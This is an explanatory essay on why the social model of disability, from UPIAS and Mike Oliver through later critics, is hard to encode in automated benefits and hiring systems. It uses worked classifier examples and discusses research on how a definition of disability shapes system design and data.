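# Why the social model of disability is hard to encode in automated decision systems

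## What is the social model of disability, and how do automated systems make decisions?

The social model of disability is the view that disability is the exclusion people meet when their surroundings do not allow for their impairments. An impairment is a lasting difference or limitation in how a person's body or mind works. A barrier is any feature of a building, procedure, tool, rule or attitude that keeps that person from taking part. Disabled activists in Britain developed the idea in the 1970s. According to *Understanding the Social Model of Disability* (Barnes, 2019), the model has since had a major influence on policy and universities worldwide, but is still widely misunderstood.

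An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that a decision is based on. Governments use them to allocate disability support, and employers use them to screen job candidates. These systems usually work from recorded facts about the person, such as a diagnosis, age or work history. Under the social model, facts about the person's surroundings matter at least as much.

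Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair works for an employer with two offices. One has a level entrance and a lift. In the other, her desk is up a flight of stairs and there is no lift. Her body is the same in both offices, but she can only get to her desk and do her job in the first. An observer's record of this would depend on which model of disability the observer follows.

| Model | In the step-free office | In the office with stairs |
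|---|---|---|
| Medical model: disability is a condition of the individual, for doctors to diagnose and treat | A spinal injury; she cannot walk | A spinal injury; she cannot walk |
| Social model: disability is exclusion by surroundings that do not allow for impairments | A spinal injury, and no barrier between her and her work | The same injury, and a barrier: stairs without a lift |
| Relational model: disability arises in social and political relations, including who gives support and who holds power | She comes and goes without asking anyone | She relies on colleagues to bring her work down, and a manager decides whether a lift is worth the money |

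Only the medical entry is the same in both places. An administrator can therefore write it down once and use it anywhere.

Scope, a British disability charity, explains the difference between the medical and social models with the example of a wheelchair user at a restaurant that has stairs and no ramp. Under the medical model, she cannot go in because she uses a wheelchair, whereas under the social model the reason is the missing ramp. Scope also lists digital barriers, such as a website that does not work with assistive technology, and attitudes, such as an employer's refusal to hire someone because of a condition. Users of the social model prefer "disabled people" to "people with disabilities" because they see disability as something society does to people, not something a person has. Scope adds that not all disabled people talk this way or find the model useful.

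### From UPIAS to Mike Oliver

In September 1972 *The Guardian* printed a letter from Paul Hunt calling on disabled people to form their own organisation. The letter led to the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS). Many of its members lived in residential institutions, and they worked mainly through confidential circulars (Barnes and Mercer, 2004, *Theorising and Researching Disability from a Social Model Perspective*).

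In November 1975 UPIAS met the Disability Alliance, an umbrella body campaigning for a state income for disabled people. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), UPIAS's best-known text, contains an agreed summary of the meeting and a commentary from each side. The Alliance wanted to concentrate on incomes. UPIAS answered that poverty was a symptom of how work, schooling, transport and housing were organised, which shut disabled people out. It wrote that "it is society which disables physically impaired people".

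UPIAS based this claim on two definitions. It defined impairment as the absence of some or all of a limb, or a defect in a limb, an organ or one of the body's mechanisms. It defined disability as the "disadvantage or restriction of activity" caused by a society that takes little or no account of people who have physical impairments. The quoted phrase came from Amelia Harris, who had published a survey of disabled people in Great Britain in 1971. Harris had used it to define "handicap", which she attributed to a loss of functional ability. UPIAS used it to define disability instead, and attributed the disadvantage to the way society is organised.

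The UPIAS commentary applies the definition to people who wear glasses. They have an impairment, but they are doubtless no poorer than anyone else, because society excludes them less than it excludes people who are blind or use wheelchairs. The degree of a person's disability therefore depends partly on which impairments a society accommodates, and it cannot be measured from the body alone.

UPIAS objected to schemes that seek a remedy in "the assessment of the individual", arguing that they lead officials to study ever more closely how each person performs everyday activities instead of asking how society excludes people. This objection bears on any scoring system, on paper or in software.

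Mike Oliver, later the first Professor of Disability Studies in the United Kingdom, named the social model and brought it to a wide readership with a 1983 book, *Social Work with Disabled People*. In *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*, Oliver (1990) recalled wanting only to give social work students and other professionals a framework they could follow, based on the UPIAS distinction. Oliver contrasted the social model with an "individual model", which locates the problem within the person and attributes it to functional limitations or psychological losses. Oliver disliked the phrase "medical model", which is still in common use, and spoke instead of medicalisation as one large component of the individual model.

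In the 1990 paper, Oliver argued that doctors are right to treat illness, but that disability is "a social state and not a medical condition", and medical training gives no expertise in social states. He objected to the power doctors had gained to decide where disabled people should live, whether they should work, what kind of school they should attend and what benefits and services they should receive. Software is now used in some of those decisions.

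### Relational accounts and official compromises

The social and relational models are not sharply distinct. Shakespeare (2004), in *Social models of disability and other life strategies*, points out that UPIAS itself defined disability as a relationship between people with impairments and a society that discriminates against them. Nordic researchers had their own relational approach, debated since the 1970s, which Shakespeare counts as another kind of social model. The British sociologist Carol Thomas proposed a further version, which keeps impairment distinct and defines disability as social oppression. Shakespeare objects that research, rather than a definition, should determine whether and how far a given person is oppressed.

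The model of disability that developers use affects what they design software to look for. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) imagine AI tools for planning healthcare and for reviewing evidence for benefits claims, and design each one under the medical, social and relational models. The tools can use the same medical records but extract different information. Under the medical model, they would extract conditions and impairments; under the social model, functional limitations and environmental barriers; and under the relational model, documented needs for support.

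The World Health Organization tried to combine the medical and social views in its International Classification of Functioning (ICF), which replaced an older scheme that disabled people's organisations and others had heavily criticised. The ICF describes a person's situation in terms of impairment, activity and participation, and treats participation as the result of both the person's features and their social and physical environment. Barnes and Mercer welcome the attention to environments but consider the compromise lopsided. They argue that the analysis still starts from the individual, and that although users can classify environmental factors, the ICF gives them no effective tools for assessing how far a policy or a place disables people.

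The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also keeps both elements. Its first article describes disabled people as including those with long-term impairments that, in interaction with barriers, may hinder them from participating in society on equal terms with others. In *Remembering Mike Oliver*, Todd credits the social model as the foundation of the convention. The wording is less radical than that of UPIAS, though, because it attributes restricted participation to impairments and barriers together, not to either alone. This definition does not settle what decision-makers must establish under national laws.

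### Pain, fatigue and the limits of removing barriers

Installing a lift removes a barrier but does not relieve pain. Crow (1992), a disabled activist who described discovering the social model as a raft in stormy seas, made this point in *Renewing The Social Model Of Disability*. Crow wrote that pain, fatigue, depression and chronic illness are a constant part of life for many disabled people, and that the movement had stopped mentioning them for fear of reviving the old picture of disability as personal tragedy. Crow still wanted to keep the model, and argued that activists had misread it as implying that impairment does not count.

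Crow also described how impairment and disability vary, with examples useful to anyone who has to record either. Someone who leaves a purpose-built home for a holiday may face access problems all day, though their impairment hasn't changed. Someone whose condition gets worse may be no more disabled than last year if they can easily get extra personal assistance. Past discrimination in schooling can still damage a person's job prospects after the impairment has gone. Barriers can also worsen impairments, as when a ramp is so steep that it causes pain or injury.

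Shakespeare and Watson (2001), in *The social model of disability*, went further and argued that it was time to leave the British social model behind. They criticised its neglect of impairment, its sharp split between impairment and disability, and its treatment of identity. In a passage quoted in Miceli's *The Disavowal of the Body as a Source of Inquiry in Critical Disability Studies*, they wrote that both bodies and barriers disable people. Miceli also quotes the feminist writer Jenny Morris on the stock image of a disabled person as a fit young man in a wheelchair. Morris says that most people with physical impairments are women, are over 60, have a chronic or progressive condition and feel unwell much of the time. The social model most easily fits a wheelchair user who faces stairs, because a ramp or lift solves nearly all of the problem for that person but not for someone with arthritis.

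Another difficulty, raised in Shakespeare's 2004 article, is that removing a barrier for one person can create one for another. Dropping a kerb helps wheelchair users but may endanger blind pedestrians. Some people manage steps better than ramps, and a typeface that suits partially sighted readers may not suit readers with dyslexia. If barriers depend on the person in this way, listing the barriers in a place requires knowing who will use it, which brings the individual's impairment back into the analysis.

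Oliver replied that critics had misunderstood the model, which he called "a practical tool, not a theory" in remarks reprinted in a memorial tribute by the Centre for Disability Studies, University of Leeds (2019). If carpenters had spent history debating whether the hammer was adequate, he wrote, people would still be living in caves. He added that endorsing the model did not mean that medical, rehabilitative or educational help for individuals was useless. He thought pain and ill-health belonged in the individual model or in a separate social model of impairment that others were free to develop. Shakespeare responded that someone given a hammer sees only nails. In *The social model of disability*, an article marking thirty years since the 1983 book, Oliver complained that people now only talked about the model while many disabled people were losing benefits and services, and that the criticism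 had had disastrous consequences for them.

The social model does not explain every difficulty in disabled people's lives, and Oliver more or less concedes this in his defence of the model, since he doesn't claim that it does. But its critics Crow and Shakespeare still agree that a diagnosis does not settle how far a person is excluded, which is the part of the model that matters most for automated decisions. It follows from their criticism that a record of barriers alone would also be incomplete, because it would leave out impairment.

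The social model is a campaigning tool, not a specification for software. In *The anti-social model of disability*, Dewsbury, Clarke and colleagues (2004), mostly computing researchers, asked what use such a theory is to people with practical design problems. In *The social model of disability as an oppositional device*, Beckett and Campbell (2015) regard the model as a description of how society disables people, which activists can use to resist this, but they caution that governments can also use it as a means of control. For instance, an agency might adopt the vocabulary of barriers but continue to sort claimants much as before.

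### How a classifier turns a record into a decision

Suppose that a benefits office pays a weekly mobility allowance and wants software to help decide claims. It has 10,000 old claims that caseworkers decided by hand. For each one the files show some facts about the claimant, and a developer picks three of them as inputs, or features:

- L is 1 if the claimant's diagnosis is on the office's list of serious mobility conditions, and 0 if not.
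- W is 1 if the claimant uses a wheelchair, and 0 if not.
- H is the number of hospital appointments in the past year.

The files also show how each claim ended, with an award or a refusal. That outcome is the label, the thing the developer wants the software to predict. A training procedure then adjusts the weight on each feature until the resulting rule reproduces the old decisions as closely as it can. A rule that assigns cases to categories from their features, as this one does, is a classifier. It might look like this:

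z = −2 + 1.2 × L + 1.0 × W + 0.1 × H

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z into a score between 0 and 1, which the office can read as an estimate of the probability that a caseworker would have made an award. A claimant with a listed diagnosis, a wheelchair and six appointments has z = −2 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.8, and a score of about 0.69.

To turn the score into a decision, the office needs a threshold above which it pays. This claimant gets the allowance if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7. Officials choose the threshold, because training does not determine where it should be. They weigh the cost of paying people who do not qualify against the harm of turning away people who do.

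Suppose two claimants have identical features. One lives on the ground floor beside a step-free bus stop, and the other on the third floor of a building without a lift. Both score 0.69, so no threshold can separate them. Adding a million more old claims with the same three features would not help, because none of the features describes a building. The developer would have to add a feature that did, and someone would have to collect the data.

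The office wants to know whether a person needs the allowance, but the label records only whether caseworkers awarded it. The award is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody measured. If caseworkers used to refuse people whose fatigue comes and goes, the classifier will tend to refuse them too, and it will look accurate because the developer checks it against the same refusals.

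In some systems, officials set the weights themselves in a points table or formula instead of having the system learn them from past cases, so there is no label. Features, score and threshold work the same way, and the two neighbours still get the same score if nobody asks about stairs.

### Deciding who is disabled, and judging everybody

In the allowance example, the office uses software to decide who counts as disabled, or as disabled enough, for support. Claimants supply evidence of their disability because they want the office to recognise it, and a wrong refusal leaves someone without money or care. The social model is hard to reconcile with this work, because UPIAS objected to individual assessment. Yet UPIAS also supported more help from the state, provided that it led towards ordinary employment and an independent life, and somebody has to decide who gets that help.

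An employer that screens job applicants, by contrast, judges everybody by a standard that is supposed to have nothing to do with disability, but the process may still put disabled people at a disadvantage. Suppose a firm ranks applicants by their speed in an online test. The label might be the performance ratings of past employees, and none of the features need refer to disability. An applicant who uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, loses several minutes because the buttons on the test page are badly labelled. The applicant's score drops, and the firm doesn't know why. The test itself is the barrier here, and someone applying the social model would ask the firm what in its procedure shuts people out. Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that hiring algorithms may fail to recognise disabled ways of living and working, and so add to disabled people's exclusion from work.

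The remedies therefore differ. A benefits office cannot leave disability out of its data without defeating the purpose of the scheme, and it probably needs to know more about each claimant's circumstances than it does now. The employer may need to know very little about the applicant's body, but it does need to fix the buttons, allow more time or find another way to assess the skill. It could fix the buttons before anyone applied.

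## Why does recording disability as a fixed fact about a person fail?

A simple function can express the social model's view of disability:

D = f(i, e, t, s)

In the social model, disability is the exclusion a person meets. It depends on their impairment, the environment (buildings, software, rules, other people's attitudes), the task, and the support available, such as a personal assistant or an interpreter. A deaf programmer may meet no barrier when writing code, a serious one in a team meeting, and none in the same meeting once an interpreter comes. Only the task and the support have changed. Nobody could fully specify how these factors combine, but a typical record holds only the impairment, which causes several problems.

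Some surveys already measure a person's health limitations separately from their disability. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic and environmental factors associated with disability in India, Laos, and Tajikistan*, used a questionnaire from the World Health Organization and the World Bank that gives each respondent two scores. The "capacity" score covers difficulties that come from health conditions alone, and the "disability" score covers difficulties the person has in their actual surroundings. Administrative records rarely contain anything like the disability score, largely because agencies collect data for other purposes.

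### A thousand wheelchair users

Suppose an agency wants to find wheelchair users who face a disabling barrier at work, so that it can pay for changes. Its area has 1,000 employed wheelchair users.

| Workplace | Wheelchair users | Share who meet a disabling barrier | Number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-free building | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| Building with steps | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 30.5% | 305 |

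If the agency's records contain only the impairment, its model has to give all 1,000 people the same score. The most accurate score is 30.5%, because 305 of them need a change. With a threshold of 50%, the agency contacts nobody and misses all 305. With a threshold of 30%, it contacts everybody, including the 695 people who don't need a change. Any other threshold also selects either everybody or nobody, so the agency can't make fewer than 305 errors.

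The score is correct as an average, since 305 of the 1,000 people meet a barrier, but it doesn't match any individual's chance, which is either 5% or 90%.

If the model also uses a feature for whether the building has steps, it flags the 300 people in buildings with steps. Thirty of them face no barrier, and the model misses the 35 people in step-free buildings who do, so it makes 65 errors.

Then landlords make 200 of the 300 stepped workplaces step-free, counting one workplace for each person. Now 900 people work in step-free buildings, of whom 45 meet a barrier, and 100 work in stepped buildings, of whom 90 do. The true rate has fallen to 13.5%. Nobody's body has changed, so doctors have no reason to amend their files, but the old score of 30.5% is now more than twice the true rate.

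The model with the building feature handles this only if someone updates the building data. It makes 55 errors with current data and 235 with the old data, because it still flags all 300 people, 200 of them wrongly, and misses 35 others. An agency that flags nobody makes 135 errors. Anyone who adds environmental data to a system therefore has to keep that data current.

### Scores that do not carry over to new settings

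The score of 30.5% comes from a weighted average:

P(D | i) = Σ P(D | i, e) × P(e | i), summed over the types of environment e

In the example this is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.305. The first number in each product is the chance that a wheelchair user meets a barrier in one type of building. The second is the share of wheelchair users who work in that type, which is a fact about the local area. Training combines them into one number that looks like a fact about wheelchair users.

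In a second city, only 20% of wheelchair users might work in step-free buildings. The true rate there would be 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 73%. A model brought over from the first city would still score everyone at 30.5% and flag nobody.

Employment rates after spinal cord injury give a rough idea of how much settings differ. According to *Labour market participation after spinal cord injury*, 38% of 9,875 people with such injuries in 22 countries had work, and national rates ranged from 10% to 61%. Labour markets, social security and rehabilitation policy may explain some of the gap. *Employment status and barriers to workforce participation* gives a similar range from earlier reviews, 11% to 74%, but links it to the severity of the injury, age at injury and time since injury. Surroundings alone therefore can't account for these ranges. Still, a developer who trained a model on one country's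 records would build that country's labour market into the score for "spinal cord injury".

*Ageing, functioning patterns and their environmental determinants* (Sabariego, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2023) looked at surroundings more directly, using a survey of 6,635 people with spinal cord injury in eleven European countries. Poor access to friends' and relatives' homes, public places and long-distance transport was consistently associated with lower functioning. Respondents reported both the barriers and their functioning at a single point in time, and six of the countries did not use random samples. People with more severe impairments will also find more places hard to enter, so the survey does not establish how much the barriers contribute to lower functioning.

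The problem of transfer is well known outside disability. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Liu and colleagues argue that a task such as "predict heart disease" always carries unstated conditions about a hospital's protocols and mix of patients. They also borrow the term "zombie predictions" from Koepke and Robinson, who used it for court risk scores that overestimate risk because they rely on data from before a reform. The old 30.5% figure becomes a zombie prediction in this sense once the landlords have done their work.

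### Change over time and the number of combinations

Impairments can change, just as buildings can. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, note that UK equality law covers conditions that recur. If someone's fatigue is severe on ten days out of thirty, an assessor who visits once has a two in three chance of arriving on a better day and recording little or no fatigue. Storing an average doesn't solve this, because someone with mild fatigue every day could have the same average. The first person may need to cancel shifts at short notice, while the second may need a shorter working day.

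Recording all four inputs to f would create a different problem, because very few past claims would match any given combination of inputs. Suppose a system distinguishes 20 types of impairment at 4 levels of severity, 10 kinds of building, 10 tasks and 5 levels of support. There are then 20 × 4 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 40,000 combinations, so a benefits office with 10,000 old claims would have an average of one claim for every four combinations. Many people also have more than one impairment. If each of the 20 impairments may be present or absent, there are 2^20 combinations of impairments, over a million, without counting severity, building, task or support.

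How a feature of the surroundings affects someone depends on their impairment. Steps shut out a wheelchair user but make little difference to a deaf colleague, and a dropped kerb that helps one pedestrian can endanger another. A formula that gives each feature the same weight for everybody cannot express this. To capture these differences, a model needs a separate term for each pairing of an impairment with a feature, and examples of each pairing to learn from. With 20 impairments and 30 features, there are 600 pairings, many of them rare.

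Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, explains why ordinary machine learning handles such cases badly. Machine learning finds patterns across many similar examples, and developers often treat unusual data as noise and prefer simpler models. Disabled people differ so much from one another that many are outliers even within a single diagnosis. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some groups. That seems right for a system that has to learn everything from past cases. But some of the pairings need no data. For example, a programmer already knows that a wheelchair can't climb stairs and can write that as a rule.

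### Knowing who is excluded, but not what to change

A correct prediction may still be of little use to someone who wants to remove the barrier. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between correct and useful predictions with two rules for deciding whom to help. Let Y be 1 if a person is excluded and 0 if not. Y(0) is the value Y would take without a given form of help, Y(1) is the value it would take with that help, X is the contents of the record, and c is a cut-off.

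- Targeting on risk: help if E[Y(0) | X] > c
- Targeting on effect: help if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > c

The first rule selects people who are likely to be excluded. The second selects people whose exclusion this particular help is likely to end.

Suppose the help is a lift that cuts the rate of exclusion in a stepped building from 90% to 5%. It lowers the rate by 85 percentage points for people in stepped buildings and has no effect for everyone else, including the 35 people who meet a barrier in step-free buildings. Those 35 may need an automatic door or an accessible toilet, but neither model in the example includes doors or toilets. If the agency records only the impairment, the estimated effect of a lift is 25.5 points for every wheelchair user, so the agency still doesn't know where to build one.

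Even the building feature could mislead. If buildings with steps tend to be old and have narrow corridors, steps will predict exclusion very well, but adding a lift alone will reduce exclusion less than the prediction suggests. Someone would have to install lifts and compare the results, or inspect the corridors, to find this out.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) shows what information about surroundings can add. It evaluates a system that uses more than 40 features to score each student's risk of not finishing high school on time. The scores were accurate. Nearly 97% of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk group. It is less clear whether the scores helped students. Placing a student in a higher-risk category may have raised the chance of graduating on time by about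 5%, but the confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%.

Perdomo and colleagues then used only features of schools and districts, such as size, budget and the make-up of the local population. These features identified students at least as suitable for extra help as those identified by the individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts, so officials could start there. The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places like New York City. It applies only partly to disability, because leaving school is a different outcome from meeting a barrier, and a district's budget doesn't show what is wrong with a building. A school can also offer tutoring to a whole year group, whereas an employer has to know whether a particular person needs a lift or an interpreter.

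### The system as a barrier

The environment e also includes the decision system. If a disabled person has to fill in a web form, take a timed test or use a camera to get a decision, that step can exclude them just as stairs can.

Extra time in an online test would help a screen reader user slowed by badly labelled buttons, but it doesn't help everyone. Binns and Kirkham describe identity checks based on typing rhythm, which may fail for people born with fewer fingers, and hiring software that compares an applicant's facial movements with those of people who did well in the past. A longer interview would not change the result for someone whose face moves differently. *The Three Praxes Framework* (2026), a review of research on disability and technology, also describes virtual reality platforms built around speech, which limit what people who don't speak can do. Software can also remove barriers,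 and the review includes disabled people who value AI tools because they can ask the same question many times without embarrassment.

When the system is a barrier, it also distorts its own measurements. Suppose two applicants would each need 20 minutes for the test on paper, but the one who uses a screen reader takes 29 minutes online. The firm wants to measure skill, but it records skill plus a delay that depends on the applicant's impairment and on the firm's own web page. It can't correct for this by subtracting nine minutes from every screen reader user's time, because the delay varies with the software, the page and the person's practice. If the firm repairs the buttons on the page, the applicant's recorded ability goes up even though their skill hasn't changed.

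The distortion then passes into later data. The firm never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have worked, so its next model is trained on data from a workforce that excludes them. If a benefits agency takes claims only through a website that some blind people can't use, its files will contain few claims from blind people, and an analyst could easily mistake this for low need.

Even the entry for impairment depends partly on who is asking. As *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) points out, disabled people choose strategically whether and how to disclose, so records are inconsistent even when an organisation sets out to collect them. They have reason to be careful. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although neither condition was likely to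 affect productivity in the job. An applicant may therefore leave the field blank because they distrust the employer, not because they have no impairment.

### Would a good enough proxy do?

One could object that a model doesn't have to contain the causes of exclusion as long as it predicts exclusion well. Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues analysed interviews with 8,504 people in India, Laos and Tajikistan, and found that capacity, age and sex explained most of the variation in disability scores. Adding environmental and further demographic factors explained only slightly more. The wheelchair example exaggerates the role of surroundings because it gives everyone the same impairment, so all the predictable variation comes from differences between buildings. In a whole population, differences in health also matter a great deal.

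The survey is weaker evidence for using a diagnosis as a proxy. Its capacity score came from questions about everyday functioning, which provide far more information than most files contain. Its environmental measures covered household finances, food and shelter, public safety and local services, among other things, but would not have picked up a flight of stairs at work. The survey also sampled the general public, and telling healthy people from ill people is easier than choosing among claimants who all have serious impairments. Several of the other associations, including those with age, employment and the use of assistive technology, varied greatly between countries, so a proxy that works in Laos may not work in Tajikistan.

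Impairment alone is enough for some tasks. An agency that wants to know how many of its 1,000 wheelchair users will need a change at work can multiply by 30.5% and budget for 305. A fire service may want a list of wheelchair users on the upper floors of a tower block. The lifts are out of use during a fire, so everyone on the list faces the same stairs, and e no longer varies. Liu and colleagues also accept that targeting on risk alone can be reasonable when the aim is to put the neediest people first, provided that officials state this aim openly.

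The proxy fails when officials use it to choose between individuals whose surroundings differ, or when those surroundings change. Liu and colleagues describe health programmes that rank patients by predicted cost, as a stand-in for how ill they are, because billing records make costs easy to obtain. A patient who can't get into the clinic would run up few bills, so predicted cost would be lowest for the patients who face the highest barriers. Predicting cost more accurately would not correct this.

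### Race and sex are social categories too

Another objection is that this problem is not unique to disability. Race and sex also depend on social arrangements, and databases store them as fixed facts too. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives the most detailed version of this argument, although it does not discuss disability.

The criticism concerns the use of causal diagrams to detect discrimination. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. In the usual diagram, one arrow runs from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which in turn affects admission. Analysts estimate the direct effect of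 sex by holding the department constant, and count that effect as discrimination.

This procedure assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow in the diagram can be changed without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption is false for sex. In their view, the tendency of men to apply to mathematics departments more often than women is part of what being a man or a woman means in this society, not a separate effect of a bodily trait. A diagram that removes this pattern but keeps "sex" unchanged no longer describes the same category.

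They compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but the rejection would not be wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because society does not otherwise treat people differently based on their earlobes. If schools began steering children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the trait would acquire a social meaning, and rejecting someone for it would be a different kind of act.

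If this is right, a database column for sex has much the same defect as one for disability, and other work on fairness suggests the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, concedes that its models put fluid identities into fixed categories such as binary gender and predefined racial groups. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that researchers should measure the social conditions around people, which current methods tend to treat as noise. The need for context is therefore not unique to disability. Other protected groups also vary internally, but disabled people vary much more. Binns and Kirkham write that the assumption of neat categories is wrong for every protected group but "especially so" for disabled people.

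The argument also shows a weakness in D = f(i, e, t, s). The function treats impairment and environment as separate inputs, as if one could always change e and leave i alone. That works for installing a lift and looking at a single working week, but less well over a lifetime, because bad surroundings can injure people and poor schooling can limit them. Installing a lift also doesn't change what colleagues think of wheelchair users, and stigma of that kind looks much more like sex as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe it.

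Disability can change more locally than sex can, and this difference seems to go beyond degree. If an employer installs a lift, someone can stop being excluded from a job there that week. A woman who applies to a different department is still a woman, and what it means to be a woman stays the same. A single entry for disability can therefore be right at one address and wrong at another on the same day, which seldom happens with an entry for sex.

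The other difference is that the remedy depends on the impairment. An employer can often stop favouring men by applying the same suitable standard to everyone, though protective equipment made for men's bodies may not fit women. But if a workplace can only be reached by stairs, treating a wheelchair user like everyone else still keeps them out. Binns and Kirkham explain that UK law reflects this difference by allowing organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others, while its rules on sex mostly apply equally to men and women.

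Most tools for checking automated systems were not developed with these differences in mind. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, classified 1,570 papers by their titles and abstracts and found that those focused on a particular kind of discrimination were often about gender or race.

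## Why do the available data and ordinary design choices favour medical definitions?

A development team can accept the social model and still build a system that relies on diagnoses, often without explicitly deciding to. The team chooses a purpose, then the records to use as input, then an output, and at each step the medical option tends to be the easiest because hospitals, insurers and benefits agencies already hold the data.

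*Definition drives design*, which Newman-Griffis and colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2023, breaks this process into steps. All the tools in the paper are hypothetical, and the researchers did not run them on real claims or measure their errors. The paper therefore shows how a definition of disability can shape a system, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does.

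### Choices that come before any training

Designers start with a tool's scope, which has two parts. Operational scope is what the tool should find and how narrow its task is. It might pick out key facts from one document or turn years of physiotherapy notes into a timeline. Application scope is the range of settings in which people will use the tool. Both require designers to decide what counts as relevant. A tool that reads single documents might use a family doctor's notes under the medical model, an occupational therapist's under the social model, or a social worker's under the relational model.

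Next, designers choose the data, but they can only use what someone has collected. Newman-Griffis and colleagues argue that if an organisation's files do not describe homes, workplaces or communities, nobody can realistically build a social or relational tool for it without first changing how it collects data. A medical tool rarely needs such a change, which is probably the main reason medical definitions become the default.

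Designers also have to decide who will read the tool's output and what they will do with it. Suppose a claimant's file contains 20 passages about barriers. One version of a tool returns 40 passages, 18 of them relevant, and another returns 10, 9 of them relevant. The first version finds 90% of the relevant passages (its recall), but only 45% of what it returns is relevant (its precision). The second has 45% recall and 90% precision. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest favouring recall when a person will review the output, since a reviewer can discard an irrelevant passage more easily than notice a missing one.

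The operational definition comes last and is the procedure that turns the chosen data into the output, such as searching reports for the names of impairments. Most design effort goes into this step, but the earlier choices have already largely settled which model of disability the tool will follow. If the tool is designed to find diagnoses, improving its algorithm only helps it find them more accurately.

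### One benefits claim under three models

In the paper's benefits case, a tool searches everything on file about a claimant for evidence relevant to eligibility and shows it to an assessor with links to the original documents. The assessor makes the decision, because Newman-Griffis and colleagues consider it inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility directly. Their example claimants have spinal cord injuries and use wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

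| Model | Sources | What the tool searches for | What the assessor receives | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Descriptions of impairments | Medical evidence matched to the legal criteria | More medical screening |
| Social | Assessments of activity and participation, the claimant's own reports, medical records, sensors in the home and surroundings | Barriers to work and daily life | Evidence of barriers, linked to what the claimant needs to function in society | More self-reported data, or a professional assessment of functioning |
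| Relational | Health and social services records, social work assessments, the claimant's reports of resources and support | Services and support the claimant has or lacks | Gaps in resources that money could help to fill | Other services, for needs that money does not meet |

Suppose a file contains the line "Spinal injury, cannot get into her bathroom alone, sister comes twice a day". The medical tool would pick out the injury and check it against the criteria, the social tool would pick out the bathroom, and the relational tool would pick out the sister, whose unpaid visits may conceal a need that the state would otherwise have to meet. An assessor who saw only the medical tool's extract might never ask about the bathroom or the sister. The tools' suggested next steps would widen the difference, because a medical tool that finds too little evidence recommends more screening, which adds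 more medical information to the file.

The researchers make the comparison easier for the social model by assuming that the files hold a wide range of material, including self-reports and, for some claimants, sensor or video data. A real agency is likely to have the medical sources already but few of the others, and many claimants would not want sensors in their homes.

Benefit rules can also favour medical definitions. If the law ties payment to listed impairments, only a tool based on the medical model produces output that an assessor can apply directly. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add that an agency committed to that model may be unwilling to accept tools based on another. They know of only limited AI development under the social model, and of none explicitly under the relational model.

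### What existing records measure

Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest asking who any dataset covers, who recorded it and what it is a proxy for. Coverage alone can rule out a dataset. If an authority records dropped kerbs and stairs only around the homes of people who already receive a benefit, the agency can't use those records to decide new claims.

Doctors often record the data. *Health problems and disability in long-term sickness absence* coded the medical certificates of 433 people on sick leave using the ICF, the World Health Organization's classification. The certificates described body functions for 83% of the patients, but activity and participation for only 35%. For about 5%, they contained nothing definite about disability beyond the diagnosis or a general statement that the patient could not work. Software searching these certificates for what patients could and couldn't do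 would therefore find nothing for almost two thirds of them. An occupational therapist's notes might provide more of this information, if the agency has them.

Some databases have a medical definition built in. South Korea's national disability register admits people only after a specialist doctor has certified them, mainly on medical grounds. *Risk of depressive and anxiety disorders in young adults with disabilities* gives these narrow criteria as one likely reason why only 1.5% of the people it studied were on the register. Another is that the study sampled only people who had attended health check-ups, which disabled people may find harder to get to.

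Researchers who use health records also have to decide how to classify patients who have no disability code. *Retrospective cohort study measuring the disparities in post-COVID conditions* counted patients as disabled if their primary care records for 2018 or 2019 contained a relevant diagnosis code, assumed that the disability lasted throughout the study, and placed everyone else in a "No disability" category. Treating a missing code as the absence of disability may be reasonable in a study of large groups, but a system that decided individual claims this way would count a doctor's failure to enter a code as evidence that the patient is not disabled.

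### How past decisions become labels

Newman-Griffis and colleagues contrast two people. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain that meets the medical criteria for disability, but faces few barriers with suitable medication and support. The other has severe arthritis and is excluded from places that require a lot of movement, but cannot get state help because they have no diagnosis that meets the formal definition. A system built on the medical model would rank these two people in the wrong order by the standards of the social model.

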